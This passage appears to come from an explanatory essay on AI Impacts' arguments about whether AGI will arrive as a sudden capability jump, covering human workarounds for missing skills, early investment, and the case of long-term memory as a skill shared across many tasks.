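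AI Impacts gives two reasons to doubt that AGI will arrive like this. First, one kind of machine or method often replaces another. If the argument were right, large jumps would therefore be common, but they are rare. Second, people can supply the skills a machine lacks. For example, drivers already use computers to find their way, so self-driving cars won't bring a sudden improvement in navigation. A system with seven of the ten skills is already valuable if people do the remaining three-tenths of each job, so even the last column changes gradually.

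A large payoff for crossing the threshold would also attract investment early. AI Impacts argues that companies would be willing to spend almost as much as crossing it is worth. The first system to do a whole job might therefore be so expensive that buyers would gain little at first, even if its technical ability had jumped.

AI Impacts concedes that people can't make up for every ability an AI lacks. A computer may react faster than any driver, but if it can't steer safely, a human driver can't make use of its speed. Language models have the opposite problem in live games, where they react too slowly. A person can't easily react for them, but a program sometimes can, as in *Minecraft*.

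The remaining risk of a jump is greatest when many tasks need the same missing skill. If each task needs three of the ten skills, adding the tenth makes 30% of all tasks possible at once. Long-term memory could be a skill of this kind, because an assistant that can't learn from last week's work is less useful in almost any job. *A Definition of AGI* notes that developers partly make up for this by giving a model long records to read, but says this fails for tasks that build up weeks of context. Such workarounds provide some of the benefit early, which makes the jump smaller when models gain long-term memory.
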